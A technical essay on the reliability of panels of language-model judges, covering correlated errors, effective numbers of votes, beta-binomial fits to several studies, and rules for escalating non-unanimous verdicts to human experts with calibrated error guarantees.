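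On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did. Its Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. It also cost seven to eight times less.

Little of this advantage came from voting, however. The panel beat its best member by 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second, and lost to one of its members, Haiku, on the third. GPT-4 may also have done badly because it brought in too much outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with a reference. An instruction not to overthink raised its score on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. Verga and colleagues showed that three cheap judges could replace an expensive one, but not that three judges are much more accurate than one good one.

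### Nine models and 1,000 sentence pairs

Kohli's experiment with nine language models, mentioned earlier, tested how much voting adds. The models judged whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of the human annotators chose. The 1,000 pairs, or items, came from a collection called MNLI, with equal numbers of pairs on which annotators disagreed little, moderately and a lot.

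The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their accuracy ranged from 64% to 72% and averaged 67.5%. The error correlation between two judges averaged 0.39. By the earlier formula, five judges with that correlation have 1.96 effective votes, nine have 2.18, and a panel of any size has at most about 2.6.

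To predict how well independent judges would do, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty according to how much the annotators disagreed. At each level, a simulation drew every judge's vote separately, using that judge's record of confusing one label with another. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. The simulated accuracy is so high partly because there are three labels, so independent judges who are wrong often split between two wrong answers. With only two answers, nine independent voters of competence 0.675 would be right 87% of the time.

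The panel was wrong on 29 of the 319 items on which the judges were unanimous, or 9.1%, which is the rate of about one in eleven given earlier. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 6% and 13%. If the judges' errors were independent, it would be about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right only 63% of the time when any judge dissented.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they split between the two wrong labels on 22 of these, so the third label prevented 22 unanimous mistakes. If wrong judges always agreed, as they must on a question with two answers, 51 of 341 unanimous verdicts (15%) would have been wrong.

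Kohli repeated the experiment on three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI uses the same three labels. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations for an event. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and the correct choice does not depend on a vote among annotators.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted under independence |
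|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' answers more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Perhaps reasoning leads similar models to the same mistakes.

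Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Two models from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average panel of seven, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

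### Checking the beta-binomial model

These data can test the beta-binomial model. The average competence of 0.675 and the correlation of 0.39 determine the model's distribution of question-level competence q, which is a beta distribution with a about 1.05 and b about 0.51. The correlation is calculated from pairs of judges, so matching it does not guarantee that the model correctly predicts how often all nine are right or wrong together.

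| Event, nine judges on MNLI | Beta-binomial model | Observed | Independent voters, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 28.8% | 29.0% | 2.9% |
| All nine wrong | 4.7% | 5.1% | 0.004% |
| Majority right | 70.9% | 72.0% | 86.8% |

The fit is very good, and other distributions with the same competence and correlation would have fit badly. If q were 0.41 on 55% of items and 1 on the rest, all nine judges would be right on 45% of items and all nine wrong on 0.5%. If q were 0 on 16% of items and 0.80 on the rest, all nine would be right on 12% and all nine wrong on 16%.

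The panel's observed accuracy should be slightly higher than the model predicts, because with three labels an answer can win with only four of the nine votes. Having three labels also means that the model cannot predict the 9.1% error rate without a further assumption about how often judges who are wrong choose the same label.

If the model also holds for larger panels of similar judges, adding judges would help very little. Majority accuracy would approach 71.9%, only one percentage point above the model's figure for nine judges. With two possible answers, doubling a large panel would divide the odds that a unanimous verdict is wrong by only about 1.5, compared with three in the earlier example with correlation 0.2.

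### How far the human labels can be trusted

When annotators disagree about an item, their most common answer may be wrong, or there may be no right answer. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and only five were in the third on which people disagreed least. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. The 9.1% is therefore a rate of disagreement with the most common human answer, and it probably overstates how often a unanimous panel is wrong about a clear question.

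The correlation itself is harder to dismiss, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On RewardBench, where annotators' votes do not determine the correct answer, the judges had even fewer effective votes than on MNLI. Kohli does not report an error rate for unanimous verdicts on RewardBench, which would have been more convincing than the one for MNLI.

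Kohli may underestimate how much difficulty contributes to the judges' dependence, because the study measures difficulty for people. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% to items of unequal difficulty, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. When the judges' errors are shuffled among items that people found about equally contentious, the average correlation falls from 0.39 to 0.06. But an item on which nearly all humans agree can still be hard for every model, for example if it depends on a word that models tend to misread. The beta-binomial model, in which variation in q is the only source of dependence, reproduces the counts almost exactly. So the experiment shows that human disagreement poorly predicts which items the models will get wrong, not that something other than difficulty correlates their errors.

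Kohli also estimates that human panels have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people, because each human panel is a random draw of ten from the 100 labels that annotators gave an item, and the correct label is defined as the most common of those 100. The human crowd as a whole therefore cannot be wrong about any item, although all the models can be wrong about the same one. A fair comparison would need questions whose answers do not come from a vote, such as the state capitals that most people got wrong.

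### Does the best judge beat the panel?

On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But someone choosing a judge does not know in advance which will be best. On MNLI, a judge picked at random is right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel. The best judge can also change from task to task. Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench.

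A panel is thus a reasonable choice for someone with no labelled examples from the task. Someone with a few hundred could usually identify a judge with a lead as large as the 6.5 points on SNLI and use that judge alone. The same examples would show how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, though only imprecisely unless the sample contained many unanimous verdicts.

Newer results are somewhat kinder to panels. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three language tasks, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 alongside older ones such as GPT-4.1. The most accurate model on AlphaNLI, Grok 4.6, was the least accurate on MNLI. A vote of all 32 beat the best single judge only on SNLI, but a vote of the five most accurate judges beat it on all three tasks:

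| Dataset | Average judge | Best single judge | All 32 judges | Five most accurate judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| SNLI | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.8% |

The five judges were also chosen in hindsight, and their lead over the best judge is small. But the comparison shows that some of the full panel's weakness comes from including poor judges, and that a panel of good judges can do better than any of its members.

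### Newer models have the same problem

Li and colleagues found no sign that newer, better models make fewer mistakes in common than those in Kohli's panel. Their 32 judges had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, fewer on each task than Kohli's nine older judges. In a separate test on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a somewhat different group of 32 judges had 1.68 effective votes.

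The effective number of votes treats each answer as either right or wrong. Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel estimates the share of people who would choose each label, which matters when people reasonably disagree. On the three language tasks, the panel of 32 judges did this about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. If the pattern of errors stayed the same, adding more judges could raise these figures to at most 2.4 to 4.0.

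We can also use the published averages and correlations to test the beta-binomial model on these judges. For panel accuracy, the table gives the model's limit for a very large panel, which 32 judges should nearly reach.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Panel accuracy, model | Panel accuracy, observed | Items all 32 get wrong, model | Items all 32 get wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.49 | 68.5% | 68.6% | 36 | 38 |
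| SNLI | 0.43 | 85.5% | 86.5% | 6 | 8 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.48 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |

The model's prediction is again close, although this panel is more than three times as large and contains different AI models. If the errors were independent, all 32 judges would almost never be wrong on the same item.

AlphaNLI has only two answers, so the four items that all the judges got wrong are unanimous mistakes. The beta-binomial model implies that all 32 judges are right on about 67% of items, which would make about 0.6% of their unanimous verdicts wrong. For nine judges from the same pool, the model gives an error rate of 1.6% for unanimous verdicts. That is much lower than the 9.1% on MNLI, even though the correlation is higher, because the judges are right far more often on AlphaNLI. The error rate of unanimous verdicts on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even when the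 effective number of votes is almost the same.

### When models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, where 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

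Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even after they controlled for company and, where known, architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information links the two models.

Part of the agreement presumably comes from the questions, since exam writers include tempting wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate from October 2026. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but that is not a realistic target for a panel, because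 with enough random guessers, at least one would also be right on almost every question.

Complete agreement on a wrong answer becomes rare when there are many models and many options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Each of the 160 had ten options. All 37 models chose the same wrong option on only one of these questions, and 36 of them did on six more.

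Shared errors also distort how models judge other models. Kim and colleagues chose one model as the judge and graded the rest against its answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

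Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges graded free-text answers without a key. They measured the similarity of two models by comparing how often the models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}}$$

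Their version also uses the probabilities each model assigns to its possible answers. If the models simply choose one of two answers and are equally accurate, κ equals the error correlation.

All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' actual accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A panel of judges similar to the model under test could therefore agree on an inflated grade even if none of them was grading its own work.

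Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They warn that as models improve and their mistakes become harder to spot, people may defer more to AI judges while those mistakes become more alike. More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so unanimous mistakes can become rarer despite the rising correlation, but more slowly than improvements in the individual models would suggest.

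### Choosing the members

If some pairs of judges are less correlated than others, choosing members carefully might improve a panel. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) studied this in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* using questions with two answers, turning each multiple-choice question into one or more statements that a model must call true or false.

In the simplest version of their model, each judge has a hidden score on each question:

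$$Z=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi$$

Here U is a part that all the judges share, such as how easy the question is, and ξ is each judge's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution. A judge is wrong when the score falls below a threshold that depends on the judge's accuracy α. Given U, the judges are independent, so this is another model of question-level competence, with a different distribution for q. With endlessly many judges of equal accuracy, the error rate of even the best way of combining their votes is

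$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the share of questions on which q is below one half, as in the earlier formula for very large majorities.

On medical exam questions, ρ averaged 0.55 among twelve models. If each judge is right 75% of the time, a panel of any size would then have an error rate of at least about 18%. At that accuracy, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.35, because ρ measures the correlation between the judges' hidden scores, not their errors. When the judges classified film reviews as positive or negative, ρ averaged 0.90. If each judge is right 94% of the time, even an endless panel would be wrong on about 5% of the reviews, compared with 6% for one judge.

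Turkmen and colleagues built panels by repeatedly adding the judge whose vote supplied the most new information about the right answer. On the medical questions, their best panel had five members and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On a general knowledge test, the corresponding rates with six members were 14.1% and 14.9%. The method tended to select strong models from different companies, whereas a rival method that only avoided redundant votes soon added weak models. The gains were small, and one of the models alone had an error rate of about 17% on the medical questions.

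Li and colleagues found slightly larger gains by replacing up to two of the most accurate judges with less similar ones. On SNLI, they replaced Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, which ranked second and fourth of the 32, with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which ranked 21st and last. The panel's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.4%. Such swaps added 0.7 to 2.7 points across three language tasks and the toxicity test, with panels of five and seven. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

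### Combining the votes differently

Kohli tried three alternatives to majority voting that might correct for the judges' shared errors. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without using any right answers. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items changed the results by at most 0.2 points. A rule that gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

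Dawid–Skene assumes that the judges are independent once the true answer is known. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan warn that methods of this kind can be confidently wrong when that assumption fails. With nine voters of competence 0.675, a unanimous verdict on a two-answer question would be right with odds of about 720 to 1 if the voters were independent, but only about 6 to 1 under the beta-binomial model that fits the MNLI judges.

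In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to model the shared causes directly. When several judges give numerical scores to the same answers, their scores may rise together because an answer is good, but also because it is long or written in a style they all like. CARE uses the correlations among the scores to separate direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. It then treats one factor as quality and uses it to weight the judges' scores. Across twelve benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

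It is hard to tell which hidden factor is quality. For numerical scores, CARE normally chooses the strongest factor, assuming that quality affects the judges' scores more than any other shared influence. If a shared preference for long answers had a stronger effect, CARE could treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a risk.

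Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as simpler rules, but did not test this claim. The limit certainly holds for unanimous votes, because a rule based only on the votes must treat a correct 9–0 verdict and a mistaken one alike, much as in the Philadelphia and Columbia example. Numerical scores, the judges' written reasons or details of the question could help tell them apart.

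### Errors that panels do correct

A panel works well against errors that only a few of its members make. *RoPoLL* combines judges' scores with a kind of average that a few extreme values cannot shift far. In tests where researchers deliberately corrupted 30% of the input, a panel of three small judges beat the best single judge, which had almost eighteen times as many parameters as the three together. This is a good reason to use a panel when one judge might malfunction or be manipulated, but a panel gives no protection against a weakness that most of its judges share.

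*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on the records of 300 patients, which required more than 10,000 assessments, too many for people to do in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each scored the models' diagnoses and reasoning, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The averages generally agreed well with those of expert panels but were consistently stricter. Voting or averaging does not remove a bias that the judges share, so adding a fourth judge with the same tendency would not have made the scores more lenient. The researchers instead adjusted the scale using 300 scores from the expert panels, which can correct a shared bias.

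## A review system that accepts unanimous verdicts

The researchers who found their AI panel too strict about medical diagnoses used expert scores to adjust the whole scale. Many projects instead divide the work item by item. Several cheap judges, such as language models or crowd workers, vote on every item. The system accepts each unanimous verdict as final and escalates the rest to a more expert, more costly reviewer.

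Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, built a dataset of 20,000 pairs, each containing an international accounting rule and a paragraph from a company's financial statements. The label records whether the paragraph complies with the rule, fails to comply or falls outside it. When GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave the same answer, that answer became the label. They agreed on 11,161 pairs, or 56%. Three junior analysts, supervised by two senior specialists, labelled nearly all the others. Running the models on the whole collection cost about $60.

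### The case for the rule

Agreement separates easy items from hard ones. In the nine-judge experiment on sentence pairs, Kohli found that the panel was right on 90.9% of items when it was unanimous and on 63.1% when any judge dissented. An expert who reviews the disputed items therefore finds the majority wrong on more than a third of them, compared with one in eleven of the unanimous items.

The rule also leaves far fewer wrong verdicts than sending the expert the same number of items at random. Of Kohli's 1,000 items, 681 had at least one dissenting vote. If an expert reviewed 681 items picked at random and the panel's majority decided the other 319, about 89 of those 319 verdicts would be wrong. When the expert reviews the 681 disputed items instead, 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts are wrong.

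*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule with a larger model in place of the expert. Small models answer first, and a question goes to the next tier only if they disagree. The method matched the accuracy of more elaborate methods for choosing between models, at an average price 2 to 25 times lower.

Suppose one judge's vote costs a fraction γ of an expert review, and the expert reviews a share s of the items. With n judges, the average cost per item is nγ + s, measured in expert reviews. For Kohli's panel this is 9γ + 0.681, so the rule saves money if a vote costs less than about 3.5% of a review. A language model's vote usually costs far less than that.

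### A thousand items through the rule

The system accepts unanimous verdicts on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts are wrong. It escalates the other 681 items to an expert. The majority is wrong on 251 of these, and an expert who never errs would correct them all, leaving 29 mistakes, or 2.9% of all items. Majority voting alone would leave 280.

Even a perfect expert can't correct those 29 mistakes, because the expert sees only the escalated items. Each mistake was accepted by nine votes to none, as were the 290 correct verdicts. An expert who errs on 5% of the escalated items adds another 34 mistakes. Disputed items tend to be hard for people too. When three analysts each labelled 161 of the disputed accounting pairs, all three agreed on only 81.

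Kohli's counts also show what happens if the system accepts verdicts with one or two dissenting votes:

| Votes needed for acceptance | Items accepted | Accepted items that are wrong | Error rate of accepted items | Items for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9 | 319 | 29 | 9.1% | 681 |
| At least 8 | 497 | 67 | 13.5% | 503 |
| At least 7 | 656 | 123 | 19% | 344 |
| Any majority or plurality | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 0 |

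Kolawole and colleagues call a rule safe if the chance that an item's verdict is both wrong and accepted is at most some small number. They acknowledge that a given panel may have no such rule, and they set their voting thresholds by testing on a small set of unseen data. Because their definition counts mistakes as a share of all items, the unanimity rule is safe at 3%, even though one in eleven of the verdicts it accepts is wrong. Someone who relies on a particular accepted verdict needs the one-in-eleven figure.

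### What more judges do

An obvious remedy is to add judges, which makes unanimity harder to reach. The beta-binomial model that fitted Kohli's panel well, with competence 0.675 and error correlation 0.39, predicts the effect. It treats each answer as either right or wrong, so judges who are wrong always agree with one another.

| Judges | Items accepted | Accepted items that are wrong | Accepted errors per 1,000 items | Items accepted if independent | Accepted items that are wrong if independent |
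|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 22% | 135 | 34% | 10% |
| 9 | 34% | 14% | 47 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| 25 | 19% | 9% | 17 | 0.005% | about one in 90 million |

The 14% for nine judges is close to the 15% the real panel would have had if its wrong judges had always chosen the same wrong label as each other.

Going from three judges to 25 cuts the number of errors the system accepts by a factor of eight. The number of items it accepts falls by a factor of about 3.1, and the error rate among those items falls by a factor of only 2.6. So slightly more than half of the improvement comes from sending more items to the expert. With 25 judges, the expert reviews 81% of the items. Reducing the error rate of accepted verdicts to 1% would take about 1,500 judges of this kind, and they would all agree on only about 2% of items.

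Even the estimate in the 25-judge row may be too optimistic. In Li and colleagues' study, where the judges' errors were more strongly correlated, all 32 judges were wrong on 38 of 1,000 items from the same task.

Independent judges would make almost no unanimous mistakes, but they would agree so rarely that they would save almost no expert time. If each errs with probability ε, the share of items on which n of them agree is (1 − ε)ⁿ + εⁿ. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses this formula to show how quickly requiring unanimity discards useful items along with useless ones. Nine independent judges of competence 0.675 would agree on only 29 items in 1,000. Kohli's judges agree on 319 because the same items tend to be easy or hard for all of them, but this correlation also makes their unanimous verdicts less reliable.

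Using better judges helps more than adding judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers to each of 400 prompts. The models were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. If the beta-binomial model holds for them too, all three would agree on 90% of items and be wrong on 3.9% of those. The expert would review a tenth of the items, but the system would accept about 35 wrong verdicts per 1,000 items, compared with about 0.5 per 1,000 if the judges were equally competent but independent.

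### Why the votes cannot reveal the error rate

Measures of agreement between judges, such as Cohen's kappa, compare votes only with other votes, so they take the same value whether the judges are all wrong or all right. The three voters described earlier always gave the same wrong answer on eight of 72 questions and voted independently on the rest. If they had always got those eight right instead, they would have agreed exactly as often, but about 3% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong rather than 25%.

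Disagreement is more informative than agreement because if two judges give different answers, at least one is wrong, whatever the right answer is. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops a logic of evaluation from this asymmetry. Disagreements rule out some combinations of scores for the judges, but complete agreement rules out none. The logic can support an alarm that goes off when the pattern of answers proves that at least one judge is below a chosen standard.

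If nine judges split 6–3, at least three of them are wrong. Adding up these minimums over all the split items in Kohli's data proves that at least 1,723 of the panel's 9,000 votes were wrong, so the judges' average accuracy was at most 81%. It was actually 67.5%. The 319 unanimous items add nothing to this minimum, and the votes alone can't rule out that all 319 verdicts were right or that all were wrong.

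Hossain and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a controlled experiment. Ten judges compared 2,000 pairs of answers, and at least three quarters of the judges agreed on 969 of them. The researchers kept every vote fixed but reversed the reference answers for 20% of all the pairs. When the reversals favoured answers with superficial features such as length, 90% of the 969 verdicts were right. Some judges had a strong position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, or second. When the reversals targeted pairs on which these judges had favoured the answer that became wrong, only 79% of the 969 verdicts were right. In this second case, the measured correlation between judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07 as the reversals increased, so the panel would have looked more independent while its verdicts got worse.

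The Dawid–Skene method does not solve this problem, because it assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, and that assumption is in doubt. Estimating the error rate of unanimous verdicts requires checking some of them against an outside standard.

### Checking the accepted verdicts

Akasukpe and colleagues acknowledge that no human has validated their 11,161 unanimous labels, and their results give a reason to check some of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 95.5% of the disputed pairs "not complied", while the analysts gave that label to 15.8%. Over the whole collection, GPT-4.1 gave it to about 64% of pairs. Its vote therefore adds less evidence than it seems to when all three models choose "not complied", as they did on 4,383 pairs.

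When people check unanimous verdicts, they sometimes find very few errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges reviewed machine-made labels for e-commerce data. An expert overturned none of the 100 labels they checked that all 21 judges had supported, but overturned 12 of 300 on which the judges had disagreed. A second expert also overturned none of the 100. At 95% confidence, these results are consistent with a true error rate of up to 3% for unanimous labels.

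*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which two rounds of language-model review agreed on 1,400 tasks. Human reviewers examined 90 of these without seeing the models' labels, and the audit changed two labels. Weighted by category, these results suggest an error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The paper rightly does not call this an upper limit. The reviewers found no errors among 40 tasks in which the models had found no inconsistency, but the true error rate in that category could still be 7%.

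The check has to compare the panel's verdicts with the outside answers. In Zhao, Yan and colleagues' *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two models marked the mistakes in other models' reasoning about audio clips. Labels passed when the two models agreed completely, and two people independently reviewed a random 200 of the passed examples. The paper reports that these two people agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions. This suggests that the examples were clear, but it does not measure how often the models' labels were right.

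A spot check can also show which kinds of verdict are most often wrong. On 26 of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, the panel's answer was "contradiction", although that is the correct label for only 16.5% of items. A reviewer who found this pattern in a sample could escalate unanimous verdicts of "contradiction" and keep accepting the others. But a spot check by itself removes few errors, since reviewing a random tenth of the 319 accepted items would find about three of the 29 mistakes.

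A review system can also use unanimity to decide what people should look at first. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions in an image benchmark on which all the models tested gave the same answer, but that answer differed from the answer key. The paper treats these only as candidates for human review, because when two of the models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

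### Setting the threshold on human labels

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turns such a check into a guarantee. The user chooses α, the highest rate at which accepted verdicts may disagree with the human majority, and δ, the probability that the guarantee fails. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the user can be 90% sure that at least 90% of accepted verdicts match the human majority.

The method needs a confidence score for each verdict and a calibration set, which is a sample of items that people have already labelled. It starts with a very strict threshold, so that it accepts only the most confident verdicts. If it accepts n calibration items at that threshold and k of them disagree with the human label, the highest plausible disagreement rate is

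$$\hat R^{+}=\sup\{R:\Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\}$$

where Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n items if each occurs with probability R. While this upper limit stays at or below α, the method lowers the threshold a little and tests again. It keeps the last threshold that passed. Jung and colleagues prove that the chosen threshold then meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

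The confidence score comes from a method called simulated annotators. The judge model sees a few examples of one person's past choices and predicts the verdict, then repeats this with other sets of examples, typically five in all. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer. The proof does not depend on this particular score, so the winning answer's share of a panel's votes could replace it.

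Jung and colleagues arranged three models from cheapest to most expensive. Mistral-7B judged first, GPT-3.5 received the items on which Mistral was not confident enough, and GPT-4 received those that were still undecided. Each model had its own confidence threshold, calibrated with a third of δ on the items that the earlier models had left undecided. If GPT-4 was not confident enough either, the system gave no verdict.

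They repeated each test 1,000 times with different random splits between calibration and test items, and δ was 0.1.

| Task | Target agreement with people | Items judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Comparing chatbot answers (Chat Arena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Comparing chatbot answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The safety margin matters. On the summaries, GPT-4 succeeded in only 47.5% of runs when its threshold just met the target on the calibration set, without a margin, and in 42% when it was trusted whenever it reported at least 90% confidence. The method also saves money. On Chat Arena, where GPT-4 alone usually missed the 80% target, one version judged 77.6% of items for about a fifth of GPT-4's cost.

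Kohli's panel made 29 errors in 319 unanimous verdicts, so with δ = 0.1 the same test puts the upper limit on the error rate of those verdicts at about 11.5%. The test would certify them as 88% accurate but not as 90% accurate. If the user needs 90%, the system has to accept nothing or find a better measure of confidence, because unanimity is already the strictest vote threshold. The test would also fail at this threshold for a panel whose unanimous verdicts are less reliable than its split ones, as in the examples with misleading questions. Everything would then go to the expert, which is expensive but safe.

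The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration items. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but at a target of 85% it judged 55.4% of items instead of 63.2%. This is encouraging, though the change was fairly mild, since both sets came from the same website. The feeds of true but misleading posts described earlier would be a harder test. If people can choose what they submit and learn which items fool every judge, they can submit more of those items after calibration.

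The guarantee is also an average over all accepted items. If 1% of them belong to a type that the judges always get wrong, the system can still meet a 90% target.

### When to accept a unanimous verdict

Whether to accept unanimous verdicts depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a share e of them is wrong, and an expert would correct those. Reviewing one verdict then prevents e mistakes on average, so accepting it without review is cheaper if

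$$e<\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a mistake}}$$

At the 9.1% error rate measured for Kohli's panel, accepting a unanimous verdict without review is worthwhile if a mistake is less than about 11 times as bad as having to do a review. A cautious user would take the upper end of the plausible range, 13%, and accept only if a mistake is less than about eight times as bad. For the *SynthAVE* labels, even the upper limit of 3% would justify acceptance when a mistake is up to 33 times as bad as a review. A wrong label in a large set of training data may well be less serious than that, but a wrongful conviction or a missed tumour is far more serious.

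When mistakes are expensive, showing that the panel is accurate enough takes a lot of expert work. If a mistake costs as much as 1,000 expert reviews, the error rate e has to be below 0.1%, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 checked verdicts without a single error. A hospital whose panel will produce only 3,000 unanimous verdicts might as well have the expert review them all. Testing the panel is worthwhile only if many more items of the same kind will follow, and someone has to keep checking a random sample of the accepted verdicts to find out whether the items are still of that kind.
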